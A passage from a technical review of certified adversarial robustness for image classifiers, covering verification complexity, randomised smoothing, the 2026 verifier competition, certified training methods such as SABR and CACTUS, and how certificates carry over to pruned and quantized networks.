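Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Take a puzzle with true-or-false variables and conditions such as "a or b or not c". Give each variable an input that the attacker can set anywhere from 0 (false) to 1 (true), which is a box with its centre at 0.5 and an ε of 0.5. For each condition, add a unit that equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For "a or b or not c" that unit is

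> max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

An attacker might cheat by choosing values between 0 and 1. To prevent this, we add the term v − max(0, 2v − 1) for each variable v. This term is zero when v is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The margin is the sum of all these terms minus 0.5.

If the puzzle has a solution, every term is zero there and the margin is −0.5, so the solution is an adversarial example. If it has no solution, every true-or-false assignment fails at least one condition. Moving the inputs away from 0 and 1 lowers that condition's unit by no more than it raises the other terms, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. The network is therefore robust exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Because the network grows only in proportion to the puzzle, a verifier that was always exact and fast could be used to solve every such puzzle quickly. This kind of puzzle is called 3-SAT, a standard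 NP-complete problem with no known fast general method.

The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out quick proofs for particular networks. De Palma's proofs, for example, take 11 seconds per image.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

An upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant also gives a certificate. An answer with margin m cannot change within a radius of m/(2L) around the input in the L∞ norm, or m/(√2 · L) in the L2 norm. Once L is known, computing the radius for any input takes one ordinary forward pass.

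For ordinary networks, the product of the layers' constants is usually too loose a limit to be useful. Brau and colleagues describe networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1 by design, so L is at most 1 for the whole network. A margin above 0.063 is then enough for a certificate at ε = 8/255. The difficulty is now in training, which has to produce large margins with a network that can't amplify differences between images.

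### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, from Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, doesn't look inside the network at all. It builds a new classifier around the old one. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the top class has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is above one half, the answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

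> R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.32, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all networks that give the top class a probability of 0.9, the most vulnerable one has a flat boundary between the top class and a single rival. A tenth of the noisy copies fall beyond that boundary, so it lies 1.28 standard deviations from the image. Moving the image by 0.32 towards the boundary puts the image on it and ties the vote. For any other such network, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

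Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the tester estimates it from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of each image to choose the class and 10,000 more to calculate a lower limit on p. The classifier abstains if that limit is below one half. For each image, the lower limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so up to ten certificates in 10,000 could be wrong on average. This guarantee is weaker than a proof from IBP or CROWN, although the tester can reduce the error rate by drawing more copies.

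The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is about 0.9993, and with σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed 0.80. Using 100,000 copies raises this maximum only to 0.95. More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. For Cohen and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) lists certified accuracies of 61% at a radius of 0.25, 43% at 0.5, 32% at 0.75 and 22% at 1.0.

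An L2 radius covers little of the L∞ box that most compression papers use. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74. A radius of 0.32 covers equal-sized changes to all the values only up to about 1.5/255.

The main drawback for a compressed network is computation. A network that keeps 0.5% of its weights does at best 1/200 of the original arithmetic, so running it on 10,000 noisy copies of an input takes at least 50 times as much arithmetic as running the uncompressed network once. The device has to run these copies itself because the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. It can use fewer copies if it needs only an answer and no radius. The device can process the copies one at a time, so they don't use up the memory that compression saved. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes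 a faster version and includes results on a Raspberry Pi 4 and an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, so smoothing on small devices is possible.

IBP, CROWN and branch and bound add nothing to the device's work if the developer runs them on test images beforehand.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε. AD-CERT, the training method of Melis and colleagues, combines attacks with IBP bounds. SortNet is a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The adversarially trained networks are De Palma's, and their certified accuracies are for the first 500 test images. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

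| Images and ε | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarially trained | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
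| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarially trained | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |

AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in all three settings. SortNet does better at 8/255, and according to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), additional synthetic training images increase its certified accuracy to 41.78%. The RobustBench record for accuracy under attack at the same ε is 73.71%, about 32 points higher. Some of that gap is due to the record network's size and extra training images, but much of it is due to the difficulty of verifying adversarially trained networks. Checking the test images that De Palma's adversarially trained network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255 would take up to 29 days at 600 seconds per image.

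ATMC's networks are also adversarially trained, so a verifier would probably certify few of their answers at 8/255 unless heavy pruning removes enough unstable units to make the search feasible.

The share of images with a proof may be slightly lower on new data than the certified figures suggest, because De Palma chose training settings using the evaluation images, which he notes is the usual practice in this field. Each proof remains valid.

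### The 2026 verifier competition

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

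The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics card. It had also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Second place went to Vibecheck, a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third in both years. An intentionally simple entry that ran only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN came ninth, ahead of four other tools.

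The benchmarks indicate how large the networks are that verifiers now attempt. Two CIFAR-100 networks had 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The largest network, a VGG16 for ImageNet, had 138 million, but some of its 18 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and were tested with an ε of only 1/255. For several benchmarks, the proposers removed images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so the share of problems solved isn't a certified accuracy.

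Some positive results in the competition are not proofs. SobolBox, which came twelfth, tests many points and, if it finds no violation, reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". A user who needs a certificate should check that the tool's method gives a sound bound.

### Objections to certification

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security". Their central point is that an altered image can also have a certificate. If an attacker has pushed an image well past the boundary into the wrong class, the wrong answer is stable and a verifier can certify it. A classifier that always gives the same answer would get a certificate for every input.

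Certified accuracy on labelled test images avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers. The constant classifier would score 10% on ten equally common classes. There are no labels in use, but a certificate can still be informative if the attacker stays within ε. If the image that the device receives has a certificate for radius ε, the original image lies inside the certified box and must get the same answer. The attack therefore hasn't changed the answer, though it may have been wrong from the start. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within ε, but doubt that real attackers will do so.

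They also object that certified radii are often so small that larger changes can still be invisible, which is true of current networks. AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 65% for changes of up to two pixel levels (2/255), but falls to 36% for changes of up to eight, which are still hard to see. Certificates at 2/255 are useful against small disturbances, but they don't show that a network can withstand every change a person would overlook.

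How a change is measured matters as much as its size. Rotating a picture or shifting it sideways by one pixel looks harmless, but at a sharp black-and-white edge it changes some values by 255 levels, which an L∞ certificate for 8/255 doesn't cover. That certificate also guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.031, while common L2 tests on CIFAR-10 use 0.5. Attack results have the same limitation, since PGD within the same L∞ limit doesn't test rotations either. These limits are a reason to choose the threat model carefully and to certify against several kinds of change where possible.

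The usual certificates also cover only the inputs that someone has checked. Certifying 4,000 of 10,000 test images proves nothing about the next image from a camera. If that image comes from the same source as the test set, certified accuracy estimates the chance that a verifier could certify it, with a standard error of about half a percentage point for 10,000 images. A device that needs a guarantee for each new input could run IBP, which takes about as much computation as two extra forward passes, or use a network with a known Lipschitz constant. Both options require a network trained for the purpose.

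The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle to certifying large networks. Cullen and colleagues call for better comparisons of time, memory and parallelism, and note that VNN-COMP leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Computation is less of an obstacle for a small network on a device, since the developer can verify it on a server before release, but the developer has to repeat the verification whenever the weights change.

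Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to rule out regions where no adversarial example exists, and they recommend giving only trusted users access to them. Restricting access helps little with IBP or CROWN under the usual threat model, because an attacker who has the weights can compute the bounds. It helps more when the attacker can only send queries.

Their broadest concern is that the word "guarantee" leads people to neglect other protections. They agree that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think users are likely to misunderstand its limits. Stating the threat model, the radius and the share of inputs with a certificate would prevent much of the confusion.

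### Comparisons that attacks cannot settle

A certificate can help prove that one network is more robust than another. At 8/255, AutoAttack shows that the true robust accuracy of AD-CERT's network is at most 36.69%, while SortNet's is certified to be at least 40.39%. Together, these bounds prove that SortNet is more robust on these test images, which attack results alone could not do.

The same test applies to compression. A compressed network's certified accuracy has to reach the original's attacked accuracy to prove that it is at least as robust. Proving ATMC's lead over two-step pruning at a kept fraction of 0.5% would require ATMC's certified accuracy at 8/255 to exceed 45.69%, the two-step network's attacked accuracy. SortNet's certified accuracy is only 41.78% even without compression, so a proof would also need a stronger attack that lowers the two-step network's attacked accuracy.

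## Training a compressed network that can be certified

Adversarial training can make the loss that PGD finds small while the true worst loss stays high. To train for certificates, we can keep both of ATMC's limits and replace the loss under attack with a sound upper bound:

> minimise over all Uₗ, Vₗ and Cₗ: the sum over (x, y) of [ an upper bound on L(θ; x′, y) that holds for every x′ in B(x, ε) ]
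>
> subject to: the same limits k and b

If the bound is small, the true worst loss is at least as small.

### The IBP loss

Cross-entropy depends only on how far each wrong class scores above or below the correct class y. The IBP loss replaces each of these differences with its upper limit over the box:

> IBP loss = ln( 1 + the sum over wrong classes i of exp( upper limit on [ score of i − score of y ] ) )

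If this loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every exponential is below 1, so every upper limit is negative and the image has a certificate.

The bound also changes which weights are worth removing. In the two-unit network that IBP could not certify, the worst loss is 0.47 with or without unit B, so pruning B does not help adversarial training, but it lowers the IBP loss from 0.91 to 0.47.

ATMC stores each weight matrix as UV + C. IBP should compute this sum before taking absolute values, because passing intervals through V, U and C separately gives looser bounds. For the third row of the 3 × 3 example, the combined weights have an absolute sum of 1.3, but the separate matrices give 1.5.

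Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100 under IBP. Training therefore has to restrict the weights severely to keep the final bound low, which greatly reduces clean accuracy. Tighter relaxations give tighter bounds, but networks trained with them have usually had lower certified accuracy than those trained with IBP. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to harder optimisation problems.

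### SABR and the small box

Müller and colleagues' own method, SABR, keeps IBP but applies it to a smaller box:

1. Run PGD in the full box.
2. Choose a half-width τ = λε for the small box, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Move the attack's final point inwards, if necessary, until the small box around it fits inside the full one.
4. Compute the IBP loss on the small box and update the weights.

With ε at eight pixel levels and λ = 0.1, τ is 0.8 levels. If the attack raises a pixel value by the full eight levels, the centre moves back to 7.2, so IBP covers increases from 6.4 to 8 levels. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches zero, SABR approaches adversarial training.

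Shrinking the box can narrow the bounds more than proportionally. For example, if a ReLU's input interval is centred on −1 with a half-width of 4, the input runs from −5 to 3 and the output from 0 to 3. With a half-width of 2, the input runs from −3 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so halving the input interval cuts the output interval to a third. Müller and colleagues prove that the output interval shrinks faster than the input interval on average when a layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, as they were in the trained networks.

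A low SABR loss on an image does not guarantee that the network classifies every allowed version of it correctly, because the worst input may lie outside the small box. To certify the trained network, a verifier has to check it over the full box.

SABR would fit easily into ATMC's training loop because it already runs PGD on every batch. Only the loss after the attack would change, and both projections would stay the same.

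### Pruning networks trained on bounds

HYDRA learns which weights to keep, and it can use certified losses as well as attacks to do so. Sehwag and colleagues combined it with CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the final bound. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

| Kept fraction | Large network, HYDRA | Large network, magnitude rule | Small network, HYDRA |
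|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.0% / 45.5% | 58.0% / 45.5% | 53.3% / 42.0% |
| 10% | 59.1% / 47.0% | 58.9% / 46.9% | 53.5% / 42.9% |
| 5% | 57.8% / 46.2% | 57.2% / 46.1% | 49.5% / 40.0% |
| 1% | 47.7% / 39.4% | 42.9% / 34.6% | 34.6% / 29.5% |

Removing 90% of the large network's weights raised its certified accuracy by 1.5 points. The choice of pruning rule made almost no difference at that size, but with only 1% of the weights left, HYDRA was 4.8 points better than the magnitude rule. The small network had fewer spare weights and was already losing certified accuracy with 5% left.

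Heavy pruning sometimes made training fail completely. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the small network with 1% of its weights had 19.6% clean and certified accuracy with both magnitude pruning and HYDRA. A network would score about the same by always predicting the most common digit. With MixTrain, another method that trains on bounds, the large SVHN network failed in the same way at 1%. At 5%, it failed with magnitude pruning but reached 53.7% certified accuracy with HYDRA.

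Networks trained for randomised smoothing tolerated pruning better. A VGG16 on CIFAR-10 had 61.1% certified accuracy before pruning, 60.7% with 10% of its weights and 54.4% with 1%. Sehwag and colleagues also took an adversarially trained VGG16 and kept the half of its weights that did best under the smoothing objective, without changing their values. The resulting network had 63.6% certified accuracy, higher than that of the network trained for smoothing from the start.

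### Pruning for stable neurons

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, use the IBP formula to explain why removing weights would help a verifier. If the half-widths entering a layer are r, those leaving it are |W| r. Zeros in W make the outgoing half-widths smaller, as long as retraining doesn't enlarge the other weights to compensate. Narrower intervals are less likely to contain zero, so fewer ReLUs are unstable and branch and bound has fewer cases to split.

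Pruning normally reduces instability only as a side effect. Li and colleagues added a penalty, NRSLoss, that targets it directly. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, the penalty is

> − tanh( 1 + l · u / γ² )

where γ is the scale that batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, learns for the neuron's channel. The product l · u is negative only if the neuron is unstable. With γ = 1, an input between −2 and 2 gives a penalty of almost 1, and an input between 1 and 3 gives almost −1. With γ = 2, the first penalty falls to zero, so the method is more lenient with channels that the network relies on. Training cannot lower the penalty by adjusting γ, because the method blocks that gradient.

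Li and colleagues pruned a seven-layer network over 16 rounds. Each round removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the others to their starting values and retrained them. The β-CROWN verifier then had up to 300 seconds for each of 200 test images. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255:

| Training and pruning | Kept | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
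| Adversarial, unpruned | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 |
| Adversarial, magnitude rule | 3% of weights | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 |
| Adversarial, whole channels | 35% of channels | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 73 |
| On bounds, unpruned | 100% | 54.1% | not given | 43.0% | 7 |
| On bounds, magnitude rule | 13% of weights | 61.0% | not given | 50.1% | 7 |
| On bounds, magnitude rule and NRSLoss | 21% of weights | 62.2% | not given | 51.2% | 6 |

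The adversarially trained rows are the most relevant to ATMC. Pruning to 3% reduced the share of undecided images from 67% to 32%, so a heavily pruned network can be partly certifiable without training on bounds. However, 13 percentage points of that reduction came from images the network no longer classified correctly under attack. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and expressiveness, because a network would be linear within the box if every neuron were stable.

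For the networks trained on bounds, pruning raised both clean and certified accuracy. But the unpruned network was a weak starting point, since AD-CERT certifies 65.08% at the same ε, so some of the gain may come from correcting an over-restricted network. Li and colleagues also verified the network after every round and used the same 200 images to choose the best one and report its result, which favours pruning. At 8/255, with half the weights kept, the gain was only 2.2 points, from 29.3% to 31.5%, which is about four images and too few to establish an improvement.

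### Replacing unstable neurons

Linearity grafting replaces an unstable ReLU with a straight line, which a verifier can handle exactly. The line's slope and offset are learned, and pruning the neuron is the special case in which both are zero.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, graft the neurons that loosen the next layer's bounds the most. They score each neuron by multiplying the width of its interval by its largest outgoing weight, so a neuron with a wide interval can still score low if its outgoing weights are small. After grafting, they fine-tune the network with adversarial training and never train on bounds. The table compares methods on a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

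| Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.13% | 63.00% | 36.70% | not given |
| Grafting | 73.16% | 57.17% | 51.60% | 39 minutes |
| IBP | 61.47% | 51.78% | 49.50% | 77 minutes |
| CTBENCH's method | 70.99% | 61.06% | 58.30% | 184 minutes |

Grafting achieved higher scores than interval bound propagation (IBP) on all three accuracy measures in half the time, but the best method that trains on bounds reached a certified accuracy nearly seven points higher than grafting. On a network with 17 million parameters, grafting raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 32.3%. Adding light pruning and a loss that stabilises the remaining neurons raised it to 51.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.56% to 68.86%. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the best certified accuracy on the small network was 21.4%.

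Grafting doesn't make a network smaller. Han and Kim removed only 30% of the smallest weights, and only to help verification. For a compressed network, grafting is more useful as a repair after adversarial training than as a substitute for pruning.

### Can pruning ever hurt a certificate?

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger claim for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The attacker alters what the network observes at each step. Under the paper's bound, the attacker can reduce the reward by at most a constant times ε times a product of layer norms. Setting a weight to zero cannot raise any of these norms, so pruning cannot raise the bound.

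The theorem applies only to the bound, which can improve even as the network becomes vulnerable. For the two-unit network, the bound is the product of norms, 1.90, while the true Lipschitz constant is 0.1 because the units nearly cancel. Pruning unit A lowers the product to 0.90 but raises the true constant to 0.9.

Even if pruning did reduce an image classifier's sensitivity, its certificate might not improve, because pruning can also reduce margins. With a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz bound of 10, the certified L∞ radius is 0.05. If pruning lowers the margin to 0.5 and the bound to 7, the radius shrinks to 0.036.

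The theorem also assumes that the remaining weights stay fixed. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that training can enlarge them, so robustness need not improve steadily, and that the bound can be loose. Robustness did not improve steadily in their experiments with simulated robots. A one-legged hopper's reward under attack rose until about 40% of the weights had been removed. A two-legged walker's reward rose at first, then collapsed when more than 50% were removed. The experiments tested only four attacks, so they don't certify robustness either.

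### Passing bounds through integer arithmetic

Quantization needs a different kind of bound if the device rounds the activations. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) models the device's arithmetic exactly. Each layer computes a weighted sum of integers, rescales it, rounds it down, caps values too large to store and applies the activation function.

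No step after the weighted sum turns a larger input into a smaller output, so the method can apply each step to the two ends of an interval and get sound limits for everything in between. For example, rounding down turns an interval from 2.1 to 2.3 into the single value 2, and an interval from 2.9 to 3.1 into one from 2 to 3. Training handles the rounding with straight-through gradients. Lechner and colleagues note that low precision makes this training difficult, which is unsurprising because a small change in a weight can shrink an interval to a single value or widen it by a whole step.

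They also built a complete verifier for these networks that runs entirely on a graphics card. It can be complete because an integer network has finitely many inputs, so a search that keeps dividing the box of inputs must eventually end. Earlier complete verifiers for integer networks relied on general constraint solvers, which don't run on graphics cards.

### CACTUS: training a set of compressed copies

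CACTUS, from Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, comes closest to a certified version of ATMC. Instead of training one network inside fixed limits, it trains full-size weights θ that should still work after several kinds of compression:

> minimise over θ: the average over compressed copies of θ of [ λ × ordinary loss + (1 − λ) × certified loss ]

Here λ balances the two losses and has nothing to do with SABR's box. The certified loss is SABR's.

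For pruning, CACTUS trains on each batch using the full network and one copy without the smallest 25% to 75% of its weights. It chooses which weights to remove again for each batch. Training still updates a removed weight through the full network, so the weight can grow and return to the copy, which is much harder under ATMC's projection. The user can later choose how much to prune without retraining.

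Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantization CACTUS replaces it with a worst-case change to the weights:

> Δ* = the change Δ, with every entry between −η and η, that gives the highest loss at θ + Δ

Training then lowers the loss at θ + Δ*. The idea is that rounding is just one of the changes this maximum covers. With evenly spaced levels a distance q apart, rounding moves each weight by at most q/2. If q/2 ≤ η, the rounded weights lie inside the allowed range, and so

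> loss at θ + Δ* ≥ loss of the rounded network

This is the paper's theorem. The main text requires q ≤ η, but the appendix requires only q ≤ 2η, which is enough for the proof.

The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, but CACTUS only approximates it with gradient steps. Like PGD on images, these steps can miss the worst change, so the loss they find may be lower than the rounded network's loss. Even an exact maximum would not certify the network, because SABR's loss is not a sound bound over the full box. The theorem covers rounded weights but not rounded activations.

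The results for different values of η suggest that part of this argument fails in practice. Rounding an 8-bit weight between −1 and 1 moves it by at most 0.004, so η = 0.1 should be 25 times as large as necessary. But with η = 0.1, the network's certified accuracy fell from 36.27% at full precision to 16.72% at 8 bits. Perhaps the gradient steps missed harmful changes, or the 8-bit version also rounded its activations, or η is not in the units of the weights. With η = 0.25, the value Xu and Singh adopted, certified accuracy was 32.65% at full precision and 28.81% at 8 bits. With η = 1, it was about 15% at both.

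The main comparison used a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Xu and Singh retrained quantization-aware IBP themselves. Clean accuracy comes before certified accuracy.

| Precision | Quantization-aware IBP | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 36.78% / 22.53% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 51.27% / 32.65% |
| 16 bits | not given | 45.35% / 12.11% | 48.16% / 31.89% |
| 8 bits | 32.57% / 20.75% | 42.18% / 1.12% | 49.38% / 28.81% |

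At 8 bits, CACTUS had eight points higher certified accuracy than quantization-aware IBP and was 17 points more accurate on unaltered images. At a perturbation size of 2/255, its lead in certified accuracy was much smaller (58.33% against 56.90%). SABR was best at full precision but lost nearly all its certified accuracy at 8 bits.

### The collapse at 16 bits

Rounding can't easily explain why SABR loses two-thirds of its certificates at 16 bits, and still less why it loses seven points of clean accuracy. A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits, so rounding normally changes a weight by no more than one part in 2,048. Over seven layers, that should widen IBP's intervals by only about 0.3%.

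Other results in the paper suggest that the collapse is specific to this experiment. At 2/255, the same design trained with SABR had slightly higher clean accuracy at 8 bits than at 16 (68.28% against 67.18%), although 8-bit rounding is far coarser. A ResNet-18 trained with SABR kept 41.23% certified accuracy at 8 bits and 2/255, compared with 17.86% for the seven-layer network. On TinyImageNet at 4/255, SABR lost only about two points at 8 bits. An error in converting the seven-layer network is a more plausible cause of the collapse than a general weakness of SABR.

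Xu and Singh used α,β-CROWN to certify the seven-layer networks, but they don't explain how they represented the 16-bit and 8-bit versions in the verifier. A loose representation of rounding could reduce the number of certificates, but it would not affect clean accuracy, which is measured without bounds. If the verifier received rounded weights and otherwise assumed exact arithmetic, the proofs apply to that idealised network, not to a device that rounds at every layer.

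The pruning tables give another reason for caution. They list 95.73% certified and 94.85% clean accuracy for one pruned MNIST network trained with SABR, but certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images. CACTUS's four pruned MNIST results at ε = 0.1 also have clean accuracies identical to the four at ε = 0.3, although these are different networks. CACTUS's large advantages may well remain after a correction, but differences of a percentage point or two deserve little weight.

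### Pruning and quantizing together

At a perturbation size of 8/255, with 70% of the weights removed individually, CACTUS reached a certified accuracy of 32.46% and SABR reached 31.73%. This is not a clear lead, because the standard deviation over three training runs was more than one point for each. CACTUS had its largest advantage when the same share was removed in whole structures, where pruning did the most damage. Its certified accuracy was then 30.41%, compared with 22.38% for SABR.

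Xu and Singh also trained one network for both kinds of compression:

| CACTUS trained for | Uncompressed | 70% of weights removed | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 51.97% / 34.76% | 51.94% / 32.46% | 38.16% / 21.64% |
| Quantization | 51.27% / 32.65% | 45.62% / 27.94% | 49.16% / 28.81% |
| Both | 50.11% / 31.87% | 48.63% / 31.20% | 42.62% / 27.51% |

Joint training lowered certified accuracy by 1.3 points compared with the specialised networks, under either kind of compression. It lowered clean accuracy more, by about three points after pruning and over six at 8 bits. Each test applied only one kind of compression, so there is no result for networks that are both pruned and quantized, as ATMC's are.

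Training for pruning took 416 minutes and training for quantization took 365, compared with 296 for SABR alone and 312 for quantization-aware IBP. Xu and Singh do not report how long it took to train for both.

### Choosing bit widths with smoothing certificates

ATMC uses the same number of bits in every layer. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ARQ*, let the number vary and choose it by its effect on certificates:

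> choose bit widths for the weights and activations of every layer to maximise the average certified radius, subject to a limit on computation

ARQ uses a reinforcement-learning agent to propose a bit width for each layer. It then quantizes the network, fine-tunes it briefly and certifies it on 500 images. The agent's reward is the change in average certified radius. The radius comes from randomised smoothing, so it is an L2 radius that holds with high probability. Certifying each candidate from scratch would be slow, so ARQ reuses information from the original network and draws only 500 noisy copies per image during the search.

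Average radius is a better target than accuracy on noisy images, because the radius grows faster as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. With σ = 0.25, raising that probability from 0.60 to 0.65 adds 0.03 to the radius, while raising it from 0.94 to 0.99 adds 0.19. A search based on accuracy would score both increases equally.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, ARQ shrank a ResNet50 from 97.3 to 14.0 megabytes and cut its bit operations to 1.5% of the original. Bit operations count each multiplication according to the precision of both numbers. The average radius fell from 0.488 to 0.472, compared with 0.460 when using 4 bits throughout. It fell further for MobileNetV2, which is already compact, from 0.457 to 0.385. The search took 72 hours for the ResNet50.

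Yang, Zhao and colleagues also tested an 8-bit ATMC network, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Its average certified radius was 0.031 at σ = 0.25 and 0.159 at σ = 1, compared with 0.432 and 0.555 for ARQ. They conclude that training against attacks brings little certified robustness. However, the comparison puts ATMC at a disadvantage, because noise with σ = 0.25 typically changes each pixel value by tens of levels, while ATMC trains against changes of at most eight on CIFAR-10. Its network failed to recognise the noisy images, so the smoothed classifier could certify little. These results don't show how the original network behaves inside the L∞ box it was trained for.

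### How much compression the certified methods reach

Certified methods have mostly used much milder compression than ATMC. The table counts only the bits for the weights themselves, not for their positions.

| Method | Compression tested | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| ATMC, not trained for certificates | 0.5% of weights, 8 bits | 800-fold |
| HYDRA with CROWN-IBP | 10% to 1% of weights, 32 bits | 10-fold to 100-fold |
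| NRSLoss on bounds, best CIFAR-10 networks | 21% to 51% of weights, 32 bits | 2-fold to 5-fold |
| CACTUS, main tests | 30% of weights or 8 bits | 3-fold or 4-fold |
| ARQ on a ResNet50 | mixed bit widths | 7-fold |

*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026), another recent example of mild compression, reports that pruned networks surpassed unpruned ones in certified robustness by 8% to 27% on photographs of faces at a compression ratio of 50%. It addresses natural variation in the input rather than changes made by an attacker.

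Xu and Singh also pruned CACTUS networks far beyond the range used in training. With 1% of the weights kept, clean accuracy at 8/255 was 19.87% and certified accuracy was 8.45%, below the 10% that a constant classifier would get. At 2/255, certified accuracy was 18.45%, less than half of what HYDRA's large network achieved. The networks differ, but HYDRA also retrains after pruning and CACTUS doesn't, so retraining is probably essential when so few weights are kept.

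None of these methods includes factorisation, and no published certified method appears to combine it with pruning and quantization. CACTUS's objective could in principle include factorised copies, and ATMC's constraints could be combined with SABR's loss. HYDRA's results suggest starting such an experiment by keeping 10% of the weights at 2/255, where pruning did not reduce performance, rather than at ATMC's 0.5% and 8/255.

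## Certifying the network that will actually run

A certificate for a full-precision network doesn't automatically cover its compressed copy. In the two-unit network, pruning unit A lowered the true smallest margin from 0.5 to −0.4, so a valid certificate for the full network would have been false for the pruned one.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, measured how often this happens with quantization. They trained a small digit classifier on MNIST, converted it to integer arithmetic at 6 to 10 bits, and ran a complete verifier on every version. The attacker could change each pixel by one or two levels. The table covers the 244 images for which all the checks finished.

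| Version | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Robust only at full precision | Robust only after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 bits | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 bits | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 bits | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 bits | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Full precision | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – |

At 8 bits, the full-precision proof did not hold for the quantized network on seven images, and at 10 bits on one. Most of the 25% at 6 bits were probably images that the 6-bit network already misclassified without an attack, since clean accuracy fell by 21 points at that precision. A developer would notice those errors by running the network on the unaltered images. The few remaining cases are harder to detect, because the network classifies the unaltered image correctly.

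A developer can get a valid certificate by verifying the final copy. If compression changes only the weights, as in ATMC, this needs no new method. Each 8-bit code stands for an ordinary number, so the developer can compute UV + C from the stored values and check the resulting network with any verifier for ReLU networks. The developer can instead prove something slightly stronger about one network and transfer the proof to another, which saves work when making many versions for different devices.

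### Carrying a proof across

Suppose that compression moves every class score by at most τ, for every image in the ε-ball. In the worst case, the score of the correct class falls by τ and the score of its closest rival rises by τ:

> compressed margin ≥ (correct score − τ) − (rival score + τ) = original margin − 2τ

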